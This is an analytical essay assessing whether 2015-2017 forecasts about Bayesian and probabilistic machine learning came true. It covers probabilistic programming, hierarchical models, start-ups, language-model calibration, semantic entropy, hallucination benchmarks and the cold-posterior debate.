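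More recently, researchers have approached the same problem with language models. *RefineStat* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes probabilistic programs and statistical diagnostics help filter and improve them. With a small model of about 7 billion parameters, the system raised the share of programs that ran in NumPyro, a probabilistic programming library, from 15–17% to 33–35%. On a task that needed a Gaussian process, the model produced no valid program without the extra checks.

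A failure rate of two-thirds would be unacceptable in a finished product, but the test used a small model. Frontier systems are now much better at programming, so the figures are a poor guide to what the approach could achieve in 2026.

*AI4BayesCode* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's plain-language description of a model into working code for Bayesian inference. The Automatic Statistician was supposed to find the model as well. The developers of the newer system say it is still slower than tools such as Stan in some settings.

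In these newer systems, a language model replaces the grammar. It can draw on the many analyses in its training data, so it isn't restricted to building blocks that a researcher chose in advance. But it can propose a model that doesn't run or makes no sense. The grammar is less likely to produce such models, and its marginal likelihoods give a principled way to compare the alternatives.

AI systems for data science now exist, as Ghahramani said they might. The score is "partly met" because the systems that write Bayesian models are still research tools. He was right that people would want to automate this work, but the newer systems don't use his group's method.

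### Hierarchical models for individuals

A hospital may have little data on each patient, and New Electronics' *Inferring the future* points out that merging all the records would blur the result because patients differ in their genes and environments. A hierarchical model estimates what patients are like in general and how much they differ, then uses this to improve the estimate for each person.

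Suppose the average blood pressure in a group is 130, and patients' true averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. A single reading has an error with a standard deviation of 15. One patient's readings average 160. If all the distributions are bell curves, the best estimate of this patient's true average is:

estimate = 130 + w × (160 − 130), where w = 10² / (10² + 15² / n)

Here n is the number of readings. With three readings, w is 0.57 and the estimate is 147. With thirty, w is 0.93 and the estimate is 158. The fewer readings this patient has, the more the estimate depends on data from other patients.

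Ghahramani wrote that personalisation is "naturally implemented" with such models. The need is real, but other techniques can also borrow information from similar people. A neural recommender, for example, can learn a list of numbers for each customer and use one shared network to turn those numbers into predictions. Customers with similar histories get similar numbers, so the system gains much of the benefit of sharing data without keeping a posterior for anyone.

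The neural approach may work well for a shop that makes millions of recommendations, since a bad one does little harm. In medicine, the uncertainty of a prediction can matter, because it may lead a doctor to order another test before starting a risky treatment. The forecasts for both fields remain unresolved, because the outcome depends on which methods hospitals and recommendation companies use.

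Marketing provides better evidence, although it concerns regions and not individuals. Google offers Meridian, a hierarchical Bayesian model that estimates how much a company's advertising contributes to its sales. It combines data from different regions, which Google says often narrows the uncertainty about the return on advertising. Meridian can handle more than 50 regions with two to three years of weekly data. It uses TensorFlow Probability, a software library for probabilistic models, so it is also an example of probabilistic programming in business.

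According to Research Live's *Google opens marketing mix model to all users*, Google launched its marketing mix model, Meridian, in March 2024 and tested it with "hundreds" of brands before the wider release. Forrester's *Is Google's Meridian The Right Open-Source MMM Solution For You?* calls Bayesian modelling the industry-standard method for marketing mix models, but notes that Meta's competing tool uses a different form of regression. Advertisers have to decide how to spend large budgets with only a few years of data, which is close to the situation where Ghahramani expected probabilistic methods to be useful.

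### The companies

Uber bought the two-year-old Geometric Intelligence in December 2016 and made it the core of Uber AI Labs. By 2026 no public system had confirmed Marcus's claim that the team could surpass deep networks, and the leading AI systems were still deep networks. The company kept its technology secret, so it is unclear from its record whether a particular Bayesian method failed.

Uber AI Labs left a useful public product, the probabilistic programming language Pyro. Stanford researchers had built an earlier language, WebPPL, in JavaScript, but had difficulty making it fast enough for neural networks. They worked with Uber on Pyro, which runs on PyTorch, a popular deep learning library. Pyro users can put neural networks inside a probabilistic model and fit it with amortised inference. By early 2019 Pyro had almost 5,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and nearly a dozen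 outside contributors.

Uber announced in May 2020 that it was closing AI Labs, as part of large job cuts during the pandemic. Pyro was open source, so others could keep using and developing it. Its sister project NumPyro was one of the languages that *RefineStat* used in 2025.

Gamalon used probabilistic programming, and its founder, Ben Vigoda, told WIRED that the aim was "automating the scientific method". It is unclear how far the company got. Prowler, based in Cambridge, hired three specialists in Gaussian processes and built systems that learned to navigate games and other digital worlds. Its chief executive, Vishal Chatrath, argued that an autonomous system has to adapt quickly and so must learn from little data. Prowler renamed itself Secondmind in 2020 and later concentrated on tools for vehicle engineers. The change suggests that it found a better market in engineering than in autonomous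 agents.

A company's closure is weak evidence about its method because companies close for many other reasons. Uber's taxi business collapsed during the pandemic, and a research laboratory with no immediate revenue was easy to cut, whatever methods it used. Start-ups also fail because they run out of money, choose the wrong customers or lose important staff.

A start-up's closing or abandoning its original plan is weak evidence that its method doesn't work. Suppose that this happens to 70% of start-ups whose method works and 90% of those whose method doesn't. Someone who gave a method a 50% chance of working should, by Bayes' rule, lower that to about 44% after learning that the start-up had closed or changed its plan. These percentages are invented, but any similar pair gives a small change.

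Twitter's purchase of Whetlab and Uber's purchase of Geometric Intelligence showed that large companies wanted the startups' researchers. But Uber may have cared more about hiring fifteen AI specialists than about any one technique, so its purchase was not strong evidence that Bayesian methods would overtake deep learning.

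## Were the forecasts right in a broader sense of "probabilistic"?

Ghahramani's two general forecasts came true in the broad sense of "probabilistic", though they deserve limited credit. Developers build language models by fitting a probability distribution to text, and many image generators contain hidden random variables. The forecasters were also right that people would need to know when an AI system's answer is unreliable. Methods that don't use a posterior over weights now provide some, but not all, of that information.

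### The best case for the forecasters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe pre-training as density estimation, the classic statistical problem of fitting a probability distribution to data. Ghahramani's 2015 review lists density estimation among the uses of Dirichlet processes, a family of Bayesian models that grow with the data.

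Diffusion models, which many image generators use, fit the forecasts somewhat better. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The partly noisy pictures are hidden variables, and the usual training objective comes from variational inference, one of the approximation methods in Ghahramani's review.

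Nobody invented the broad reading afterwards to rescue the forecasts. Ghahramani used it himself in both the 2015 review and the 2017 lecture.

The broad forecast was also less obvious in 2015 than it looks now. DeepMind had recently trained programs to play Atari games by trial and error, and it was reasonable to expect the most capable AI to come from that approach. Anyone who had instead predicted that it would come from fitting a distribution to text would deserve a lot of credit, but Ghahramani had said that his focus would not be on predicting words.

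### The case against, and the scores

The review also contains good evidence for the narrow reading. Near the end, Ghahramani wrote that most optimisation-based methods have "probabilistic analogues which handle uncertainty in a more principled manner". His first example was the Bayesian neural network, which he was presenting as an improvement on the ordinary kind. In the University of Oxford lecture, he said that the only valid way to predict within the framework is to average over every parameter setting. He told the audience, "You don't pick the best one," whereas training a language model does pick a single setting.

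Ghahramani had also used deep networks as his example of systems that leave out uncertainty about their own parameters, so counting the same kind of network as a success for his thesis would contradict his own argument.

| Forecast | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic modelling "will continue to play a central role" | Met, with little credit | Not met |
| The coming decade "promises substantial advances" | Met, with little credit | Partly met |

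On the narrow reading, the "central role" forecast fails because frontier systems are not known to keep a posterior over their weights. The "coming decade" forecast does better because it required only substantial advances. By May 2025 researchers had made real progress with Gaussian processes, hierarchical models and probabilistic programming, though much less in AI than in science and statistics. On the broad reading, enormous advances came well before the deadline.

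### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Some researchers have proposed that a network with fixed weights can still do something close to Bayesian inference. If a prompt contains a few solved problems, a language model can often solve the next one, even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Suppose a developer trains a network on many lists of patients' reactions to drugs. For half of the drugs, 90% of patients react badly, and for the other half, 10% do. Nothing in a list identifies the kind of drug. To reach the lowest possible loss, the network has to predict 0.5 for the first patient on a new list and, if that patient reacts badly, 0.82 for the second. These are the same predictions that averaging over models A and B gave in the earlier drug example. More generally, the best prediction is:

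P(next | context) = Σ P(next | context, task) × P(task | context)

The sum runs over all the tasks that could have produced the text so far. This is the Bayesian prediction formula with tasks in place of parameters, and the prior is how common each task was in the training data.

The argument describes a perfect predictor, and a real network may fall short of one. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) sets out a condition that a Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. The model makes a prediction about the second patient before it is given any results, then makes up a result for the first patient and predicts again. The new prediction can differ from the original, but its average over many made-up results must equal the original, because made-up data contain no new information. In the drug example, half of the made-up results are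 bad reactions, which raise the prediction to 0.82, and the other half lower it to 0.18, so the average is still 0.5.

The paper reports experiments in which language models violated this condition, which is evidence that they don't perform exact Bayesian inference. The models could still be approximately Bayesian on tasks that were common in their training data, where the argument about the lowest loss is most convincing.

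Even a model that met the condition perfectly would not satisfy the narrow reading, because its predictions would reflect uncertainty about which task the prompt belongs to, but not about whether its weights describe each task correctly. If training had left it with the wrong rate for one kind of drug, the average over tasks would include the error, and the output would give no sign of it.

### Calibration before fine-tuning

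A base model, which has only been pre-trained, can be surprisingly well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using questions with open-ended answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 70%.

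More than 650 experiments covered models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference to calibration, which was good even in models with under a billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this as a by-product of maximum likelihood training. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Shifting some probability away from its most likely answer on those questions would lower the loss, so training should already have found such an easy improvement. The explanation holds only if the network can anticipate how its answers will be distributed before it produces the first word. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind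 remain. They assume that training finds these improvements, which is plausible and has partial theoretical support.

Every prompt in these experiments contained five worked examples, so the results are also relevant to in-context learning. Roughly Bayesian base models would be expected to have good calibration, but good calibration doesn't show that the models are Bayesian. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even if it learns nothing from the examples.

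This is a mixed result for the forecasters. Calibration matters as Ghahramani thought, in the sense that a model that predicts text well tends to be well calibrated. But developers achieved this without designing a system to represent uncertainty.

### What fine-tuning does to calibration

The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot often damages its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third version that was also trained on people's preferences between answers. Training on example answers still uses the maximum likelihood objective, but preference training rewards the favoured answer rather than accurate probabilities.

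*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports instead that instruction tuning made calibration significantly worse, while reinforcement learning from human feedback had little further effect. The harm from instruction tuning grew with longer training and with badly distributed synthetic data, so differences in training may explain why the two studies disagree. In both, calibration worsened somewhere between the base model and the chatbot. The size of the loss is harder to judge because researchers sometimes pick bad cases on purpose. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses four open models chosen because they were notably poorly calibrated.

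The chat format may be part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate the effects of the format and the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

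Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a small plurality of the samples, so the model was underconfident. Their theory predicts this, since a network that needs to work through a problem can't predict its final answer in advance. The good calibration found for short answers may therefore not carry over to current systems that reason at length.

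Some of the damage is easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a quick experiment with temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even when raised above 1. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human feedback. With two possible answers, this would lower 99% confidence to about 86%.

Calibration alone can be a misleading target, however. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), the average gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence in its judgements about humour and its accuracy was 33 percentage points. A simple rescaling cut the gap to 3 points, but the Brier score improved only from 0.337 to 0.235, not far below the 0.25 that results from always giving 50%. The rescaled figures roughly matched accuracy on average but still gave little indication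 of which judgements were right.

### Semantic entropy

Gal's hope was for software that warns a doctor when it is guessing. Eight years after his thesis, he and three Oxford colleagues published a method that does something like this for language models. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aimed to catch confabulations, by which they mean wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model may name the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and the wrong one, KRAS G12D, on another. The method has three steps:

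1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers for short questions.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the groups.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If p(c) is the probability of group c, the formula is:

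semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group as p(c), so it works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. If all ten answers name G12C, the entropy is 0. If seven name G12C and three name G12D, it is 0.61. Software could then withhold the answer or send the question to a person.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model may phrase the same answer in many ways. Entropy computed over exact wordings would count "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as different answers.

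Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where chance would give 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. Semantic entropy was clearly better than the alternatives, but it still ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order.

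The method cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception, it gives the same wrong answer ten times and gets an entropy of 0. The grouping can also be too strict. When some answers gave only the year of a broadcaster's launch and others gave the full date, the method treated them as different and reported uncertainty. The tests used models from around 2023, and asking the model directly worked better with larger models, so the method's advantage may have shrunk since.

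Farquhar and colleagues present the work as an adaptation of classical probabilistic machine learning, which is fair. But all ten answers come from one set of weights, and the method does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The work supports the forecast that uncertainty would matter, but not the narrow forecast about how systems would represent it.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked an open language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They trace such errors to pre-training and to how developers test their models.

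The first cause is that some facts follow no pattern. By this argument, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents an earlier version of the argument and suggests that post-training reduces false statements partly by making the model less calibrated. A calibrated model can still make false statements because it can spread its probability sensibly over many dates and then state one that is wrong.

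The second cause is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a positive expected score. If a wrong answer lost one point, a guess with probability p of being right would score 2p − 1 on average, so guessing would raise the expected score only when p was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers in this way. They think adding a few more tests for hallucination would not be enough, because developers would still tune their models to the existing ones.

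The incentive is clear from the arithmetic. How much of the overconfidence it causes is less clear, since preference training can damage calibration too.

### The best results of 2026

One benchmark already uses such a penalty. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced in November 2025, awards one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing when the model declines to answer. In an earlier 2026 edition of the leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first with a score of 33. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it led with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43.

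Much of the progress seems to come from models having more factual knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its score of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time instead of declining. For GPT-5.5, which got 57% correct and scored 20, that rate was about 86%. The newer model is better on both counts but still usually answers when it should decline. A model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 1%, which shows that a system can avoid false answers without much factual knowledge.

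The strongest models look better when judged by the confidence they state. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

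| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access | 0.105 |
| Random guessing with 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Within each generation, larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones *ConfidenceBench* tested, so the top score may now be lower. Small models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

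The tie between the best models and the volunteer overstates how good the models' confidence estimates were, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved the score by about 0.04. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 with a constant confidence of 70.5%, so varying it improved the score by about 0.10. The volunteer was therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though one person is a very small sample.

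### Did the need for uncertainty hold up?

The claim that trustworthy systems need to represent uncertainty counts as "met" for factual question answering, where better uncertainty estimates would prevent some serious mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evaluations in which language models invented court decisions with complete confidence, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that declining to answer the most uncertain questions raises accuracy on the rest. The claim was too strong if it meant that systems would need to report their uncertainty well to be capable in general, because models became extremely useful while still doing this badly.

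Repeated sampling, rescaling and penalties for wrong answers now do much of what the forecasters expected Bayesian methods to do. They require little enough computation to use with large models, and the best systems' stated confidence is clearly informative. But developers publish little about how well calibrated their own models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the check as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some calibration results.

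It is still an open question whether systems also need uncertainty about their own weights. Comparing several weight settings might expose a learned error that repeated sampling from a single setting misses, but all the settings might share the error if it comes from the data.

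## Why did Bayesian neural networks spread less than forecast?

Bayesian neural networks spread less than forecast mainly because they needed much more computation than ordinary networks and improved predictions less than their supporters expected. Methods that needed less computation provided part of the benefit, and pretraining let ordinary networks handle many tasks with little data. Some forecasts also relied on weak reasoning that a careful reader could have spotted at the time.

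### From need to adoption

The argument for Bayesian methods usually began with a need, such as the need for diagnostic programs that indicate when their answers are uncertain. For adoption to follow, Bayesian inference also had to meet that need better than the alternatives, and companies had to find it worth the expense. Someone who gave each of these three conditions a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones held, should have given adoption a probability of only about 0.5.

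People still needed estimates of uncertainty, but this need did not lead them to adopt Bayesian neural networks. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues wrote in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that, as of early 2020, nobody had publicised a deployment of these networks in industry, even though the algorithms had improved over the previous five years. In 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues wrote that deep learning had not made estimating uncertainty obsolete.

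This is strong evidence that a need for uncertainty estimates does not guarantee demand for Bayesian methods, but weaker evidence about what the main forecasters got wrong. Gal wrote mostly about what systems should do, and readers may have mistaken his recommendations for predictions. The explanation also does not show which of the later steps failed.

### Arguments about ideal reasoners

Cox's axioms and the Dutch-book theorems support the rules of probability, but they give little reason to prefer a Bayesian neural network to an ordinary one. An ordinary classifier's probabilities already add up to one. If it assigns 0.6 to rain, it assigns 0.4 to no rain, so no combination of bets on the two outcomes at those odds guarantees a loss. Coherent probabilities can also be badly wrong, as when a forecaster assigns 0.9 to rain in the Sahara every day and 0.1 to no rain.

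Bayesian methods differ from ordinary training in how they update beliefs as data arrive. The theoretical guarantees for this updating assume a suitable prior and an exact calculation, and engineers have neither. Papamarkou and colleagues point out that the Laplace and variational approximations can give a different posterior when the same network is written with different parameters, although the true posterior would not change.

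Wenzel and colleagues tested the case where the assumptions hold by generating artificial data from small networks drawn at random from the prior, which made the prior correct by construction. The ordinary posterior gave the best predictions on this data, as theory requires, but not on real photographs and film reviews.

This objection is logically strong, because the axioms describe a perfect reasoner and do not imply that an approximation to one would have any particular advantage. Ghahramani knew that exact inference was generally infeasible, so his mistake, if he made one, was expecting approximations to keep most of the ideal method's benefits.

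### Data became less scarce

Many supporters of Bayesian methods expected a shortage of data to hold deep learning back, but pretraining made that shortage less important. A developer first trains a network on a huge general collection, such as text from the web, where the network learns to predict the next word and nobody has to label anything. The weights then encode grammar, facts and common patterns of argument. The developer adapts the network to a narrow task by training it on a few hundred labelled examples or by putting a few examples in the prompt.

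A rough calculation shows why so few examples can be enough. At best, a yes-or-no label halves the number of rules that still fit the data. Finding one rule among a million therefore takes about 20 labels, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If pretraining has already narrowed the plausible rules to 16, four labels may be enough. Pretraining thus partly substitutes for an informative prior, although the network keeps only one set of weights. The anonymous Slashdot commenter of 2017 made much the same point.

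When Uber bought his company in December 2016, Marcus said that some problems in language and driving would never have enough data for the "brute force" approach of deep learning, according to WIRED. He believed that conversational machines and self-driving cars on public roads would need systems that can learn from small amounts of data.

The forecast about language is scored "not met". By 2026 chatbots could hold long conversations on almost any subject, and their developers had built them by training large networks on enormous amounts of text. Marcus could still be right about some language problems, such as translating a language with few written records, but he was wrong about conversation, which was his own example.

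For driving, the claim remains open. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers without a human driver in several American cities, though only within limited areas. These cars use detailed maps and laser sensors as well as brute-force learning. Engineers can also test them in simulated crashes, which partly answers Marcus's argument that nobody can crash real cars on busy roads to collect data. A car that could drive almost anywhere after learning mainly from recorded driving would prove him wrong.

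Bayesian neural networks also did not reliably perform better when data were scarce. Wenzel and colleagues trained networks on smaller and smaller parts of two data sets. With photographs, the Bayesian predictions got worse gradually while those from ordinary training got much worse, but with film reviews the Bayesian predictions got worse quickly instead.

The evidence that pretraining explains the limited spread of Bayesian neural networks is strong for language and weaker elsewhere. A laboratory studying a new class of molecules may find little relevant general data to pretrain on, which would help explain why Gaussian processes have remained popular in scientific discovery. Even for large models, Papamarkou and colleagues consider Bayesian methods attractive in fine-tuning, where data are often scarce.

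### What a good posterior costs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of how a nearly exact Bayesian neural network behaves. They sought the best possible approximation to the posterior, however much computation it took.

They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that treats the current weights as a particle on a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The program gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many tiny steps, and proposes its final position as a new sample. An accept-or-reject check corrects for errors in the steps. Their method was "full-batch", meaning every step used the whole training set.

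For CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, the calculation had three parts:

- One sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a pass through 40,960 images.
- One chain produced 290 samples, of which Izmailov and colleagues discarded the first 50.
- Three chains therefore took 3 × 290 × 70,248, or about 61 million passes.

They spread the work over 512 TPUv3 devices, Google's processors for machine learning. By comparison, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained an ordinary 20-layer network on the same kind of photographs in 200 passes for *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). The nearly exact posterior thus took about 300,000 times as many passes, for a network that was tiny by 2026 standards.

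Izmailov and colleagues called their method impractical for most uses and did not recommend it to engineers. A fairer comparison is with methods an engineer might use. The table lists the resources each method needs, as multiples of those for one ordinary network. The figures are based on the accounting by Ovadia and colleagues, assuming that dropout leaves training unchanged.

| Method | Training | Storage | Each prediction |
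|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | Just over 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout at test time, five runs | About 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If one training run costs $200 million, training an ensemble of five costs $1 billion. Five copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1, at 810 gigabytes each, would take up about 4 terabytes, and every answer would need five times the computation. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between one model and five that each get a fifth of the computing power.

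A larger single model is not always better than an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their image network to test whether the ensemble was better only because it was bigger. Widening the network did not improve its accuracy or calibration on moderately or heavily distorted images. A developer who mainly wanted reliable confidence might therefore choose the ensemble. But frontier developers compete largely on what their models can do, which gives them a reason to put the whole budget into one model.

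Ghahramani claimed in 2015 that probabilistic methods were already "computationally competitive with traditional methods", even with millions of data points. This claim is scored "partly met". Some approximations needed little extra computation. The Laplace approximation, for example, adds none during training and afterwards takes about as much as a few more passes through the data.

As late as 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get variational inference working on ImageNet. It did so poorly on 37 million advertising records that they left it out of the comparison. They also had trouble training scalable Gaussian processes on either data set. These problems suggest that the methods were not generally competitive in 2015 either.

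The best-supported explanation is that Bayesian neural networks need more computation than ordinary ones. Researchers measured the difference directly, and supporters of Bayesian methods agree about it. But computation alone can't explain why methods that need little extra, such as dropout at test time, did not become standard in leading systems.

### What the extra cost bought

Ovadia and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates on inputs unlike the training data, the situation that worried Gal. They trained networks on photographs, news posts and advertising records, then changed the test data in controlled ways. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They then compared the networks' confidence with their accuracy, and the table shows the average gap in percentage points. "Typical" is the median gap across the distorted test sets, and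 "hard" is the gap that a quarter of those sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, typical | CIFAR-10, hard | ImageNet, typical | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout at test time | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

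Averaging over an ensemble of networks clearly helped, and five networks gave most of the improvement. Methods more commonly called Bayesian had mixed results. Variational inference was the best method under heavy distortion on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Gal had used, but not on harder data. Dropout improved calibration on ImageNet, but its median Brier score was 0.754, slightly worse than the 0.733 of an ordinary network, while the ensemble scored 0.667.

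None of the methods was reliable when the inputs were very unfamiliar. In a test with DNA sequences, the networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and then received a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

These results could simply mean that the approximations were poor. Izmailov and colleagues could test this because they had something close to the real posterior. They compared it with an ensemble of 50 networks and with Langevin dynamics, a random walk that needs less computation because it uses only a small batch of images at each step.

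| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On normal images, the nearly exact posterior was 6 points more accurate than one ordinary network, but only about 1 point more accurate than the ensemble. On distorted images, it had no advantage. This surprised Izmailov and colleagues, because researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for this situation.

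The ordinary network in this comparison was also at a disadvantage because Izmailov and colleagues did not use data augmentation, the common practice of adding flipped and shifted copies of the training images. They left it out because it has no clean interpretation in a Bayesian calculation. Wenzel and colleagues did use it, and their ordinary 20-layer network reached 92.2%. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the number of training images, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, an engineer who wanted accuracy would have tried augmentation long before Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

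The posterior was better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar pictures, a problem Gal illustrated with a cat shown to a network trained only on dogs. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often a picture from another collection received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. For photographs of house numbers, the posterior scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85, but a specialised detector that needs no posterior scored 0.99.

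### The dispute over "cold" posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues asked whether a more accurate posterior was even a sensible goal. They sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power:

p(θ | D, T) ∝ [P(D | θ) × P(θ)]^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the formula gives the ordinary posterior. Lower values give a "cold" posterior, which is equivalent to counting each example 1/T times and sharpening the prior to match. If model A has an ordinary posterior probability of 60% and model B has 40%, lowering T to 0.1 raises model A's share to 98%. As T approaches zero, only the peak of the posterior remains.

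Cooling improved predictions in both of the experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, although it should make them worse if the model and prior are suitable, because it discards uncertainty that the data have not removed. With CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy improved clearly at temperatures below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 the averaged predictions were better than those of a single ordinary network. With film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Without cooling (T = 1), both Bayesian models did worse than ordinary training. Cooling also improved calibration and Brier scores, which are supposed to be the strengths of a Bayesian method.

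They then checked possible causes one at a time:

- Inaccurate sampling was unlikely, because their sampler passed several diagnostic tests and agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks.
- Too few samples could not explain the effect, since they estimated that even infinitely many would leave T = 1 behind.
- Noise from using small batches of data was not enough either, because cooling helped at every batch size they tried.
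- The prior looked suspicious. Networks drawn at random from it put nearly all photographs into the same few classes, which nobody would expect of a sensible classifier. But making the prior wider or narrower did not remove the effect.

Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had often sharpened their posteriors to get good results, in two cases unintentionally. The team knew of no published Bayesian deep learning method that performed well without sharpening.

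Adlam, Snoek and Smith partly defended cooling in the first reply, *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020). They argued that the usual priors assume far too much noise in the labels. People labelled the CIFAR-10 photographs carefully, so a second label for the same picture would add almost no information. A cold posterior may therefore be closer to what researchers believe about the data. Snoek had also co-written the paper by Wenzel and colleagues.

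In a more critical reply, Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier code without data augmentation, and the effect disappeared. Augmentation adds altered copies of each image, so counting the data more than once is arguably reasonable. In their own test with film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried.

Augmentation cannot explain the original result for film reviews, however, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use it there. Izmailov and colleagues used a much narrower prior for the reviews and a more exact sampler, and either could explain why their result differed. They also found that cooling helped with distorted images, so they did not show that it was never needed.

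Later work suggests that the cold posterior effect has more than one cause. In experiments with film reviews, *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) reports a strong effect for bell-curve approximations but only a very mild one for sampling methods, so crude approximation seems to be one cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects the effect to underfitting, where the ordinary posterior fits the training data too loosely.

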